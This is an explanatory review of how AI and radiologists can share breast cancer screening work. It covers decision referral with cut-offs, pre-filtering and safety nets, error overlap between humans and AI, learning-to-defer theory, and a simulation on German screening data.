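# Complementarity between AI and human errors in triage: when referring only uncertain cases to people beats either alone

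## Decision referral and the terms used to judge it

In decision referral, an AI system decides the cases on which it is confident and people decide the rest. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed it under that name in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, for reading mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer. Most of the evidence still comes from breast screening. Radiologists are scarce and nearly all screening mammograms are normal, so programmes would welcome any safe way for radiologists to read fewer of them. The more ambitious hope is that the AI and radiologists together will also make fewer mistakes than either would alone.

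In a breast screening exam, a radiographer takes four images of a woman without symptoms, two of each breast. Software turns them into a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means more suspicion of cancer. The programme sets two cut-offs in advance. If the score is below the lower one, the exam is classed as normal and leaves the queue. If the score is between the cut-offs, the software gives no classification and a radiologist reads the images without its help. If the score is above the upper cut-off, a radiologist first reads the images without seeing the score. If she finds them suspicious, the exam goes forward as it would have without the software. If she calls them normal, an alert called the safety net prompts her to look again.

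Pre-filtering means removing the low-scoring exams from the human queue. The two cut-offs form the referral rule, which determines whether the AI's answer or the human's counts in each case.

The programme chooses where to put the cut-offs. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a commercial version of the scheme, made by the Berlin company Vara, at twelve German sites. The cut-offs were meant to put about 60% of exams in the low group, which are labelled "normal", and 1.5% in the high group, which can set off the safety net. The remaining 38.5% or so depend on the radiologists alone. This version also uses separate models for the two ends of the scale, one tuned to avoid clearing cancers and the other to avoid raising false alarms.

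Versions of decision referral differ in who makes the final decision. In the simulation by Leibig and colleagues, the AI's decision was final for both low-scoring and high-scoring exams. At the German sites, radiologists still read the exams labelled normal and could reject an alert. In their review of thirteen studies, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) use the term for systems that automatically recall the woman when the score is very high. In *ESR Essentials*, written for the European Society of Breast Imaging, Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) treat every commercial tool as an optional aid whose findings the radiologist may always overrule. That advice is hard to reconcile with a scheme in which nobody reads the low-scoring exams.

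### How a screening programme reads mammograms

Programmes in the United States typically use single reading, in which one radiologist judges each exam. Most European countries use double reading. In the German version, two radiologists read every exam independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the exam still seems suspicious after that discussion, the programme recalls the woman, meaning it invites her back for further tests such as ultrasound, extra X-ray views or an MRI scan, and sometimes a biopsy.

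Very few of these women have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues followed 461,818 women. For every 1,000, about 118 had an exam that went to conference, about 42 came back for tests, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had breast cancer. So roughly six in seven recalls were false alarms.

The 6 in 1,000 are screen-detected cancers. Others are found later, often because the woman notices a lump. A cancer diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is called an interval cancer. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, counted both kinds in Norway between 2004 and 2021. For every 1,000 exams, double reading found 5.9 cancers, and another 1.8 were diagnosed as interval cancers within two years.

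Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader or a system detects. In the Norwegian data, double reading found 5,977 of 7,789 cancers, a sensitivity of 76.7% if every interval cancer counts as a miss. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar sensitivity, 73.8%, for radiologists working without AI in the control group of MASAI, a large Swedish randomised trial.

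Specificity, the share of healthy people whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in the same Swedish group. Because cancer is so rare, a change of one percentage point in specificity affects about 10 of every 1,000 women screened, which is more than the number who have cancer. Cancer's rarity also makes accuracy, the proportion of correct answers, nearly useless here, since a program that cleared every exam would be right more than 99% of the time. When people say that a combined system is more accurate in screening, it is worth checking whether it improves sensitivity or specificity without worsening the other.

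Sensitivity also depends on which cancers are counted. Oberije, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence*, compared an AI system with the first of the two human readers at three British centres. Of 1,718 screen-detected cancers, the human found 90.8% and the AI 85.9%. On the earlier mammograms of 293 women with interval cancers, the AI flagged 31.7% and the human 7.2%. Some cancers the first reader flags still go undetected at screening because colleagues may overrule her. With the two groups pooled, sensitivity was almost the same, at 79% for the human and 78% for the AI.

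A comparison that uses only screen-detected cancers favours the human readers, who together found all of them, while one that uses only interval cancers favours the AI, because the human process missed them. Leibig and colleagues counted only screen-detected cancers, which guarantees that two readers together have a sensitivity of 100%.

### Three other uses of AI in screening

An AI system can replace one of the two readers, so that one radiologist still reads each exam. The AI then classifies every exam, including those where its score carries little information, which it would leave undecided in decision referral. In most of the studies of this design that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, a human settles any disagreement between the AI and the radiologist.

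The software can instead be used for advice, with its marks and scores shown to every reader. The radiologist still makes every decision and reads as many exams as before, but she sees the AI's output while forming her own judgement. Leibig and colleagues hid the score until after the first human judgement so that it wouldn't mislead the reader.

Pre-filtering without a safety net most resembles decision referral, since the AI clears the low-scoring exams in both. Unlike decision referral, though, it cannot raise sensitivity if radiologists read the remaining exams as before, because it does not help them find cancers they would have missed. It can lower sensitivity by clearing exams with cancers they would have found. It can still improve specificity by clearing healthy women whom a radiologist would have recalled.

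Hovda and colleagues found 107 screen-detected cancers among the 70% of exams with the lowest AI scores in the Norwegian data. If the AI had cleared those exams without human reading, the programme would have missed these cancers, and its sensitivity would have fallen from 76.7% to a little over 75%. The same group included 625 interval cancers, but they don't affect the comparison because the radiologists had not detected them either.

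A safety net could alert radiologists to the 1% of exams with the highest scores. Those exams included 147 interval cancers. Radiologists had already sent 51 of them to consensus and then cleared them, so the AI alone picked out the other 96. If an alert had led to a diagnosis in all 96, the safety net would have nearly offset the 107 losses. That assumption is generous, since radiologists can dismiss alerts, but it shows why a scheme meant to raise sensitivity needs a safety net for the highest scores as well as a rule for the lowest.

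### The four joint outcomes

Whether an AI system and a radiologist fail on the same cases matters most for combining them, and comparing their sensitivities does not show this. On any case, both are right, only the radiologist is right, only the AI is right, or both are wrong.

Three studies report enough data to count the four outcomes. For Norway, the counts can be calculated from the totals that Hovda and colleagues give at each cut-off. In Korea, Kwon, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, linked the mammograms of 89,855 women to the national cancer registry and found 143 cancers within a year. In Germany, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, ran an AI system alongside double reading for 15,356 women. The German totals can also be used to count the four outcomes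 for women without a cancer diagnosis, where a wrong answer means sending the exam to the consensus conference unnecessarily.

| Cases | Both right | Only human right | Only AI right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 7,789 cancers, AI flags top 10% of exams (Hovda and colleagues) | 5,546 | 431 | 692 | 1,120 |
| Norway, the same cancers, AI flags top 3% | 4,871 | 1,106 | 344 | 1,468 |
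| Korea, 143 cancers (Kwon and colleagues) | 79 | 21 | 17 | 26 |
| Germany, 115 cancers (Lehnen and colleagues) | 92 | 13 | 10 | unknown |
| Germany, 15,241 women without a breast cancer diagnosis | 13,092 | 851 | 1,028 | 270 |

In Korea, the radiologists found 100 cancers and the AI found 96, but they disagreed on 38 of the 143 cancers. The human-only-correct share is the proportion of cases that only the human got right, here 15%. The AI-only-correct share, the proportion that only the AI got right, is 12%. These percentages may not apply to a European programme, because the women were young, 44 on average, and most had dense breasts, which make tumours hard to see on an X-ray.

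The two Norwegian rows describe the same women and the same software, and differ only in the cut-off. Moving from the 10% setting to the 3% setting halves the AI-only count and more than doubles the human-only count. The number of cancers that only the AI finds therefore depends on how many exams it is allowed to flag. The 10% setting favors the AI somewhat, because the radiologists recalled only 3.2% of women, although they discussed 8.9% in consensus. At the 3% setting, which is close to the human recall rate, the AI alone finds 67% of the cancers, well below double reading.

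The German row has an unknown cell because Lehnen and colleagues did not follow the women for long enough to learn of interval cancers, so their count leaves out any tumour that both the radiologists and the AI missed. Every study that stops at screen-detected cancers has the same gap.

Among the German women, the radiologists and the AI disagreed on 1,879 exams of those without a cancer diagnosis and 23 exams of those with cancer. A rule for choosing between the two will therefore apply almost entirely to healthy women, and it has to identify the few cancers among many false alarms.

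These counts bear on the subject's two main questions. The first is when a combination beats both of its parts, which is called complementarity. This requires cases in both of the middle columns and a referral rule that can tell them apart. The second is how far shared misses, the cancers that neither side detects, limit the gain, since no division of the work can recover them. In Norway, shared misses make up 14% of all cancers at the 10% setting and 19% at the 3% setting.

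Some of those cancers were probably undetectable on the screening images. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists who knew the diagnosis re-examined the screening images of 46 women with interval cancers. (Tomosynthesis is a layered form of mammography.) They still judged the images truly negative in 19 cases. They classed 8 as plain misses, 10 as showing a faint but significant sign, and 9 as showing only non-specific signs.

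In the same review, an AI model had given 27 of the 46 exams an intermediate or high risk score, which would count as a detection in most tallies at some cut-off. But in 11 of the 27, the model had marked the wrong place, so an alert would have sent the radiologist to look at healthy tissue. Hovda and colleagues counted exams by score alone, so the 692 interval cancers in the top row of the AI-only column are best read as an upper limit on the number the AI had correctly located.

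## When a combined system can beat both of its parts

Once a programme knows who is right on which exams, it can work out whether a referral scheme would succeed. Suppose the AI decides some exams and refers the rest to people. The scheme differs from the AI alone only on the referred exams, so it beats the AI alone if and only if people are more accurate than the AI on those exams. It differs from people alone only on the exams the AI keeps, so it beats them if the AI is more accurate there.

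A combined system beats both the AI and the radiologist when two conditions hold. Among the referred exams, those that only the radiologist gets right must outnumber those that only the AI gets right, and the reverse must hold among the exams the AI keeps. Exams on which both are right or both are wrong don't affect the comparison, since it makes no difference whose answer counts. A radiologist who makes more mistakes than the AI on average can therefore still improve on it, if the system sends her the exams on which she does better.

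Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved that conditions of this kind are necessary and sufficient for a combined system to beat both of its parts, provided it combines two yes-or-no judgements and keeps their answer when the human and the AI agree. They also looked at seven clinical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In one study, 12 radiologists in Italy classified knee scans. When they overruled the AI, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, so they would have done better to overrule it less often. When they switched to the AI's answer, they were right 46 times and wrong 21 times. Their final accuracy was 77%, slightly better than their unaided 76% but below the AI's 80%.

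In a study of bowel lesions, 21 endoscopists reached a final accuracy of 80%, compared with 77% for their own first answers and 73% for the AI. They were right 954 times and wrong 251 times when they overruled the AI, and right 827 times and wrong 540 times when they switched to its answer. Final decisions were more accurate than both the first answers and the AI in three of the seven studies.

If either the AI or the radiologists are better overall, a programme needs to check only one condition, because a system that beats the better of the two also beats the other. When the AI is better, the condition is that radiologists do better than it on the exams it refers. But cancer is so rare in screening that it makes sense to apply the conditions separately to women with cancer and to healthy women.

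### The most that a perfect rule can add

In the bowel study, the doctors reached the right answer 245 times after they and the AI had both started with the wrong one. A referral rule cannot do this because it only selects one of the two existing answers, so at best it is right whenever either the doctor or the AI is right.

The accuracy of such a perfect rule is the ceiling. It equals the share of cases that both sides get right, plus the human-only-correct share, plus the AI-only-correct share. A perfect rule therefore improves on the AI alone by the human-only-correct share, and on people alone by the AI-only-correct share. Its gain over the better of the two is the smaller of these two shares, because the more accurate side has the larger share of cases that only it gets right. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, give this result and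 measure both shares for people who check the output of AI systems.

In the Norwegian data, when the AI flags the top 10% of exams, it finds more cancers than double reading does, with 6,238 of the 7,789. A perfect rule for combining the two would add the 431 that only double reading found and reach 85.6%. When the AI flags only the top 3%, double reading finds more, with 5,977 cancers, and a perfect rule would add 344 and reach 81.2%. In the Korean data, which had 143 cancers, a perfect rule would add 17 to the 100 that the radiologists found.

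Flagging every exam that either the AI or the human readers find suspicious is a crude way to reach the ceiling for cancer detection, but it also flags more healthy women. The German counts from Lehnen and colleagues show how many more. In that study, flagging an exam means sending it to the consensus conference.

| Rule | Cancers flagged, of 115 | Women without cancer flagged, of 15,241 |
|---|---|---|
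| Radiologists alone | 105 | 1,298 |
| AI alone | 102 | 1,121 |
| Flag if either does | 115 | 2,149 |
| Flag only if both do | 92 | 270 |
| Perfect referral rule | 115 | 270 |

Flagging every exam that either the AI or the radiologists flag finds 10 more cancers than the radiologists alone, but it also sends 851 more healthy women's exams to the conference. Requiring both to flag an exam removes most of the false alarms but misses 13 cancers that the radiologists had flagged. A referral rule is useful insofar as its results come closer to the bottom row than those of these fixed rules.

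### How shared misses set the ceiling

For cancers, the ceiling is everything except the shared misses, and the number of shared misses depends on how strongly the two sides' errors go together. Let a be the share of cancers that the AI misses and h the share that the human misses. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one side says nothing about the other, both miss a cancer with probability ah. If they tend to miss the same cancers, the shared misses exceed ah, and the excess is the covariance of the two errors. The coefficient φ is this covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, √(a(1−a)) and √(h(1−h)). Rearranging gives

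share of shared misses = ah + φ√(a(1−a)h(1−h))

If an AI misses 15% of 1,000 cancers (a = 0.15) and a human misses 13% of them (h = 0.13), then ah is 0.0195 and √(a(1 − a)h(1 − h)) is about 0.12.

| Error correlation | Both find | Only human finds | Only AI finds | Both miss | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0 | 740 | 130 | 110 | 20 | 98% |
| φ = 0.4 | 788 | 82 | 62 | 68 | 93% |
| Full overlap | 850 | 20 | 0 | 130 | 87% |

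The AI finds 850 cancers and the human 870 in every row. With independent errors, a perfect rule would find 110 cancers more than the human alone. With φ at 0.4, the gain shrinks to 62. With full overlap, the AI also misses everything that the human misses, and the ceiling is simply the human's own 87%. (In this last case φ is about 0.92. It could reach 1 only if the two miss rates were equal.)

In real screening data, AI and human errors are far from independent. The Norwegian counts give a φ of about 0.58 at the 10% setting and 0.56 at the 3% setting, and the Korean counts give about 0.39. At Norway's 10% setting, independent errors would have produced about 360 shared misses, but there were 1,120.

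Some of this overlap is unavoidable, since radiologists and software examine the same images and some tumours don't show up on them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models the human and the AI as drawing on a common pool of information, and defines the overlap as the part of the AI's information that the human already has. In this model, the overlap stays roughly constant as the AI improves, if the AI keeps drawing on the same sources. A better AI would then extract more from the mammogram but gain no information that the mammogram lacks.

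Improving the AI also changes which side adds to the other. Suppose the AI in the example improves until it misses only 50 of the 1,000 cancers, while the human still misses 130 and φ stays at 0.4. Shared misses fall to about 36 and the ceiling rises to 96%. But the human finds only 14 cancers that the AI misses, so even a perfect referral rule can add no more than 14 to the AI's total. Referral can help most when the two sides are about equally good and err on different cases.

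### What a filter removes and what a safety net adds

Pre-filtering alone can remove human false alarms but cannot raise sensitivity, because the AI makes the final decision only on exams it calls normal. If radiologists would find D cancers by reading every exam, and the AI clears L of those, they find D − L with pre-filtering, which cannot exceed D.

This argument assumes that radiologists read the remaining exams as they did before, but they might not. They have more time for each exam, and a larger proportion of the exams show cancer, which could make them more willing to recall patients. A programme could also lower the threshold for recall and accept more false alarms in place of those it had avoided. In each case, any extra cancers detected would come from the change in how people read.

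If the filter clears 30 of the 1,000 cancers in the example and its errors are independent of the human's, it loses about 26 detections, because the human would have found 87% of those 30. Sensitivity then drops from 87% to about 84.4%. If the errors overlap fully and the 30 are among the 130 cancers that both miss, the filter loses no detections. If φ is 0.4 and the 30 are typical of the AI's misses, it loses 16 or 17.

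When the AI and radiologists miss many of the same cancers, letting the AI clear low-scoring exams looks harmless, but the AI can also add less to what radiologists find. In the lowest-scoring 70% of Norwegian exams, the radiologists found only 107 of 732 cancers. If their misses had been independent of the AI's scores, they would have found about 560, and clearing those exams without a radiologist would have lost far more detectable cancers. An alert based on the AI's highest scores could not recover the 625 cancers the radiologists did not find, which make up more than a third of all the interval cancers in the data.

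A safety net can raise sensitivity by catching cancers that the radiologists miss but the AI finds. The gain is the number of those cancers that score above the upper cut-off, multiplied by the share of alerts on them that the radiologists accept. Sensitivity rises if this gain exceeds the detections lost to the filter. With φ at 0.4, the AI in the example finds 62 cancers that the radiologists miss. If half of them set off an alert and the radiologists act on half of those alerts, the programme gains about 16 detections, roughly the same as the 16 or 17 it loses to the filter. With full overlap, the AI finds no cancers that the radiologists miss, so the safety net adds no detections.

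A safety net also produces new false alarms when it leads a radiologist to change a correct "normal" to a recall. Measuring the combined system's effect on false alarms therefore requires counting both those the filter prevents and those the safety net adds.

### Referring when the AI is unsure

The cut-offs in decision referral apply an idea much older than AI in screening. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) set it out for pattern recognition, and there is now a research field on classifiers with a "reject option", which can decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the modern form. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer carries none, and declining to answer carries a fixed penalty c, which is less than 0.5. If the classifier's best answer has probability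 p of being right, the average penalty for giving it is 1 − p, so the classifier should answer if p is greater than 1 − c and decline otherwise. With c at 0.2, it answers "cancer" if the probability of cancer is above 0.8, answers "healthy" if it is below 0.2, and declines in between.

This is already a referral scheme with two cut-offs, which move when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose a false alarm carries a penalty of 1, a missed cancer 100 and a human reading 0.2. Clearing an exam with cancer probability p now carries an average penalty of 100p, so the AI should clear it only if p is below 0.002. The upper cut-off stays at 0.8. These penalties are invented, but they show why a sensible lower cut-off in screening can lie below the average cancer rate.

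*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is optimal only if the estimated probabilities are correct, and proposed a separate threshold for each class to deal with errors in them.

A larger difficulty for referral is that the fixed cost c treats the person as equally reliable on every case the AI passes on. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for declining to answer. A case may be ambiguous, for instance because healthy and diseased examples look alike in the available data, or it may be novel, meaning unlike anything in the training set. A radiologist may well do better than the AI on an image from an unfamiliar machine, but she may do no better if the image does not contain the answer.

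In an invented example, an AI and a radiologist have 200 exams to judge, 100 of type A and 100 of type B, but the radiologist has time for only 100.

| | Type A, right answers | Type B, right answers | Total of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Radiologist alone | 50 | 95 | 145 |
| Refer type A, where the AI is less sure | 50 | 80 | 130 |
| Refer type B, where the radiologist does better | 60 | 95 | 155 |

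Referring the cases the AI is least sure about makes the combined system worse than either the AI or the radiologist alone. The AI's confidence correctly ranks type A as harder, but the rule fails because type A is even harder for the radiologist.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out when the two approaches agree. They studied cascades, in which a model passes difficult cases to a second model that uses more compute, but the mathematics is the same if the second judge is a person. The best rule refers a case if the second judge is more likely than the first to be right, by enough to justify the time or money spent asking. Referring by the first judge's confidence alone gives equally good results if the second judge's advantage grows as that confidence falls. This holds, for example, if the second judge is equally accurate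 on every case, because the cases the first judge is least sure about are then the ones where asking helps most.

They also describe situations where confidence is a poor guide to which cases to refer. One is when the second judge is a specialist who is excellent on some cases and poor on others, as in the example above. Another is when labels are noisy, so that some cases are close to a coin toss for everybody and referring them wastes effort. Confidence can also mislead when the cases in use differ from the training data, because the first judge's probabilities may no longer be accurate. In these settings, they got better results by training a small additional model to estimate the benefit of referral, without changing the main models.

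Radiologists are probably closer to the specialist than to the equally accurate judge, because they find some cancers easily and miss others that the AI flags. Any rule that refers only uncertain cases also leaves the AI's confident errors uncorrected, such as when it gives a cancer a very low score.

### Learning to defer

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) extended the option to decline a case into a choice of who should decide it, which they called learning to defer. When a model is trained with a reject option, each case adds either the model's own loss or a fixed penalty c to the total that training minimises. They replaced c with the decision-maker's actual loss on that case, and proved that the older method is the special case in which this loss is the same on every case.

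Their example is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The model does badly on melanomas without pigment, so under Chow's rule it should pass them to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. It should defer more readily on diseases that the doctor knows well.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best possible rule when every error costs the same. Write x for what the model can observe about a case. The system should defer if

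highest class probability given x ≤ probability that the expert is right given x

An ordinary classifier never estimates the right-hand side. To learn it, Mozannar and Sontag need training cases that include both the expert's decision and the true answer. They add "defer" to the model's possible outputs. Training pushes the model towards the true label on every case, and also towards "defer" on cases that the expert got right. They proved that minimising this training objective leads to the best possible rule when there is no restriction on the functions the model can represent.

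The expert's strengths can also change what the model should learn. In one example, the data contain two groups, and the model can only draw a straight line between the classes. The expert is perfect on the larger group. A model trained on its own fits a compromise line across both groups and probably fails to separate the classes in either. A model trained together with the expert can ignore the larger group and fit the smaller one well. It would score badly on its own but work well with the expert. A screening programme that buys finished software cannot retrain it in this way, but it can still fit the referral rule to its own radiologists. CoDoC takes a similar approach, using past cases to estimate where clinicians have the advantage over an AI.

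*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes later research that extended the method to several experts and even to a population of them. These extensions more closely match a programme with many radiologists of differing skill.

Even the best rule of this kind falls short of the ceiling, because it can only choose whoever is right more often about exams that look alike. A perfect rule would choose whoever is right about each exam. In the invented example, the best referral rule gets 155 of 200 exams right, while a perfect rule would get 179 if the errors are independent within each type. Closing that gap would take more information about individual exams.

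### The no-free-lunch theorem

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no fixed formula is guaranteed to combine an AI's and a radiologist's probabilities of cancer safely, even when both probabilities are trustworthy. Such a formula would have avoided the slow work of collecting human decisions for training.

Peng and colleagues assume that each source is calibrated, which means that of all the exams to which it gives a 30% chance of cancer, 30% do show cancer. A strategy is any fixed formula that turns these probabilities into a yes or a no, such as averaging them or following the more confident source. They call a strategy reliable if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate source. Although this is a very weak requirement, they proved that every reliable strategy essentially always follows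 the same source and may depart from it only when another source is completely certain.

The construction in their proof yields a concrete case with 34 exams, 28 with cancer and 6 without. Each of two readers behaves as follows:

- On 15 exams the reader gives an 80% chance of cancer, and 12 of them are cancers.
- On 5 exams the reader gives 40%, and 2 of them are cancers.
- On the other 14 exams the reader is certain of cancer, and is right.

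Both readers are perfectly calibrated. Each gets 29 exams right and 5 wrong. The errors are 3 healthy exams rated at 80% and 2 cancers rated at 40%. On each of the 6 healthy exams, one reader gives 80% and the other 40%, so following the more confident reader gives the wrong answer on all 6. On every cancer at least one reader is certain, so this strategy gets all the cancers right, for a total of 28, one fewer than either reader alone.

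The error arises because a reader's 80% is correct on average over all the exams that receive it, but not over those to which the other reader gives 40%. Calibration describes each source separately, while a combination depends on how the two behave together. Records of both readers' answers and the outcomes would show that whenever one reader gave 80% and the other gave 40%, the woman was healthy. A rule that used this fact would get all 34 exams right.

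Peng and colleagues proved that a fixed strategy may well beat both sources in a particular hospital, but will do worse than both in other possible settings. Staff cannot tell from the probabilities alone which kind of setting they are in. Amin and colleagues overstate this result when they summarise it as showing that, without data on how the sources behave jointly, a combined prediction better than each source's own is impossible except under restrictive conditions. The theorem also doesn't establish how common the bad settings are. The 34 exams are contrived, and real exams may be more favourable to a combined system.

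The proof also leaves several ways to combine sources reliably. One requires independence. A majority vote of independent jurors, each right more often than not, beats a single juror, but errors in screening are correlated, with φ around 0.4 to 0.6. Another requires certainty. A calibrated source that is completely certain is always right, so the AI can safely overrule a radiologist when it is completely certain. A safety net resembles this arrangement, but a probability of 95% is not enough for the guarantee, and no screening software can offer 100%. The proof also covers only the plain count of errors. Peng and colleagues point out that if the sources give probabilities and the penalty is the squared error, averaging them is reliable. They do not settle the question for other ways of counting errors, such as weighing a missed cancer far more heavily than a false alarm, as a screening programme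 does.

The most practical route is to collect the AI's answer, the human's answer and the outcome for the same exams. Learning to defer and any check of the two conditions both depend on such data. In screening, the data take years to collect because interval cancers appear only with time. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, add that complementarity can be measured only afterwards, and that little is known about how well it survives a software update or a change in how people work. Pre-filtering makes it harder to monitor, because once nobody reads the low-scoring exams, the programme has no radiologists' answers for them and cannot check whether the AI still does better there.

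## A simulated referral scheme on German mammograms

A screening programme with double reading already has most of the records needed to test referral. Leibig and colleagues collected 1,193,197 exams of 453,104 women, taken at eight German screening sites between 2007 and 2020. For each exam, they had the separate decisions of two radiologists working without AI and a record of whether screening then found a cancer. They ran their AI system on the same images and calculated what would have happened if its answers had been used for some of the exams.

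### The data and the cut-offs

The researchers split the women from six of the eight sites into 70% for training, 15% for validation (choosing the system's settings), and 15% for a first test. The other two sites supplied an external test set of 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams. The external set is the harder test because an AI system can learn quirks of particular clinics' images and then do worse elsewhere.

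The AI is a neural network that learned from biopsy results and from outlines that radiologists had drawn around the suspicious areas.

About 3.4% of the exams in the external set show cancer, compared with roughly 0.6% in ordinary screening, because the researchers deliberately included extra cancers and extra exams that had gone to a consensus conference. They weighted the exams to restore the usual mix in calculating their results. They counted an exam as normal only if the woman had a negative result at another screen at least two years later.

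The researchers tried sixteen pairs of cut-offs on the validation data and chose the pair with the best trade-off. They set the lower cut-off so that 97% of cancers scored above it, so the filter would wrongly clear the other 3%. They set the upper one so that 98% of normal exams scored below it, and the other 2% would count as highly suspicious. They did not use the test sets to choose the pair, so the main result is not just the best of sixteen test results.

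The simulation used the AI's answer for exams outside the two cut-offs and the radiologist's original decision for those between them, without anyone rereading the mammograms. The researchers averaged the two readers' results, so "the radiologist" in their comparison is a typical single reader, judged before any consensus conference.

### Results at the two new sites

On the external set, the radiologist had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 93.4%. The AI alone was worse on both, at 84.6% and 91.3%. Decision referral was better than either, at 89.8% and 94.3%, and correctly cleared 63.0% of exams as normal. Out of 1,000 cancers, decision referral would flag 898, compared with 872 for the radiologist and 846 for the AI. Out of 1,000 healthy women, it would flag 57, compared with 66 for the radiologist and 87 for the AI.

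The gains over the radiologist, 2.6 percentage points of sensitivity and 1.0 of specificity, are too large to be due to chance. At the six original sites, sensitivity rose by 4.0 points and specificity by 0.5. The smaller gain in sensitivity at the new sites may be partly because their radiologists missed fewer cancers to begin with.

The improvement varied by type of cancer. At the new sites, sensitivity rose by 4.9 points for in-situ cancers, which have not yet spread into the surrounding tissue, and by 2.5 points for invasive ones. It rose by 4.4 points for cancers that appear as calcifications (specks of calcium) and by 1.9 points for those that appear as masses. Leibig and colleagues found no subgroup in which referral significantly lowered sensitivity, whereas the AI alone did worse than the radiologist in several.

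### Why a weaker AI can still help

The AI alone uses a single cut-off to turn every score into a yes or a no. The researchers set it so that the AI matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 86% on the validation data. This cut-off lies between the two used for referral. The AI alone and the referral scheme therefore give the same answers on low-scoring and high-scoring exams, and differ only on the middle group, about a third of the total. Using the radiologist's answers instead of the AI's for that group raised overall sensitivity by 5.2 points and specificity by 3.0.

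The scheme keeps the radiologist's answers on the middle exams and replaces them with the AI's at the two ends, so its gains of 2.6 and 1.0 points over the radiologist alone both come from exams on which the AI was confident. The AI was worse overall because it did badly on the middle exams, which the scheme leaves to the radiologist.

The researchers also measured how well the AI separates cancers from normal exams without fixing a cut-off. They used the standard measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal exam, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AI's AUROC was 0.951 on all the external exams and 0.982 on those it classified with confidence.

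That increase is weaker evidence than it looks. Leaving out the middle scores raises the AUROC of almost any scoring system, because the pairs it ranks wrongly tend to have similar scores. The important comparison is with the radiologist on the same confident exams. Leibig and colleagues plotted her results on those exams, and they fell below the AI's curve, so the AI could have found more of the cancers at her rate of false alarms. The scheme therefore met the condition for beating people working alone.

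### What the filter loses and the safety net gains

In the simulation, the filter lowers sensitivity and raises specificity, and the safety net does the reverse. The two act on different exams, so their effects add up. Changing one cut-off while holding the other fixed therefore shows what that part contributes. The table gives results on the external set for four of the sixteen pairs of cut-offs, described by their error rates on the validation data.

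| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams correctly cleared by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| Referral: filter clears 5% of cancers, safety net flags 1% of normal exams | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral: filter clears 3%, safety net flags 1% | 88.4% | 95.0% | 63.0% |
| Referral: filter clears 3%, safety net flags 2% (main result) | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
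| Referral: filter clears 1%, safety net flags 2% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 44.5% |

When the filter was set to clear the most exams and the safety net to flag the fewest, sensitivity was 0.4 points below the radiologist's, a difference that could be due to chance. The filter cleared some cancers that the radiologist would have found, and the safety net recovered about as many that she had missed. Specificity still rose by 2.5 points, and nearly three-quarters of exams needed no reading. A programme desperately short of radiologists might therefore choose this setting to reduce workload and false alarms, though not to find more cancer.

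Reducing the share of cancers that the filter clears from 5% to 3% raises sensitivity by 1.6 points, but it lowers specificity by 0.9 points and returns about 11% of all exams to the radiologist. Increasing the share of normal exams that the safety net flags from 1% to 2% adds another 1.4 points of sensitivity and lowers specificity by 0.7 points, without changing how many exams the filter clears.

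Of the sixteen pairs, eight raised both sensitivity and specificity on the external set. Seven others raised sensitivity but lowered specificity.

The bottom row also gives an estimate of what the safety net adds by itself. The filter in that row clears only about 1% of cancers, so it can lower sensitivity by at most about 1 point, if the cut-off behaves at the new sites as it did on the validation data. The net gain in that row is 3.8 points, so the safety net must add between 3.8 and 4.8 points. The radiologist missed 12.8% of the cancers, so the AI scored roughly a third of those above the upper cut-off. In the main result, the filter removes between 1.2 and 2.2 points of this gain.

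The filter lowers sensitivity by less than the share of cancers it clears. When it clears 3% of cancers instead of 1%, sensitivity falls by a further 1.2 points, not 2. The radiologist had apparently missed about 40% of those extra cancers, although she missed only 13% of cancers overall. As in the Norwegian data, cancers that the AI scores as low risk are also harder for radiologists to detect.

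*Strategies for integrating artificial intelligence into mammography screening programmes* (Fisches, 2024), a later simulation with the same company's software, supports this division of labour. It compared seven ways of using the AI on German, British and Swedish exams, and only the filter without a safety net showed no potential to improve the programme's results.

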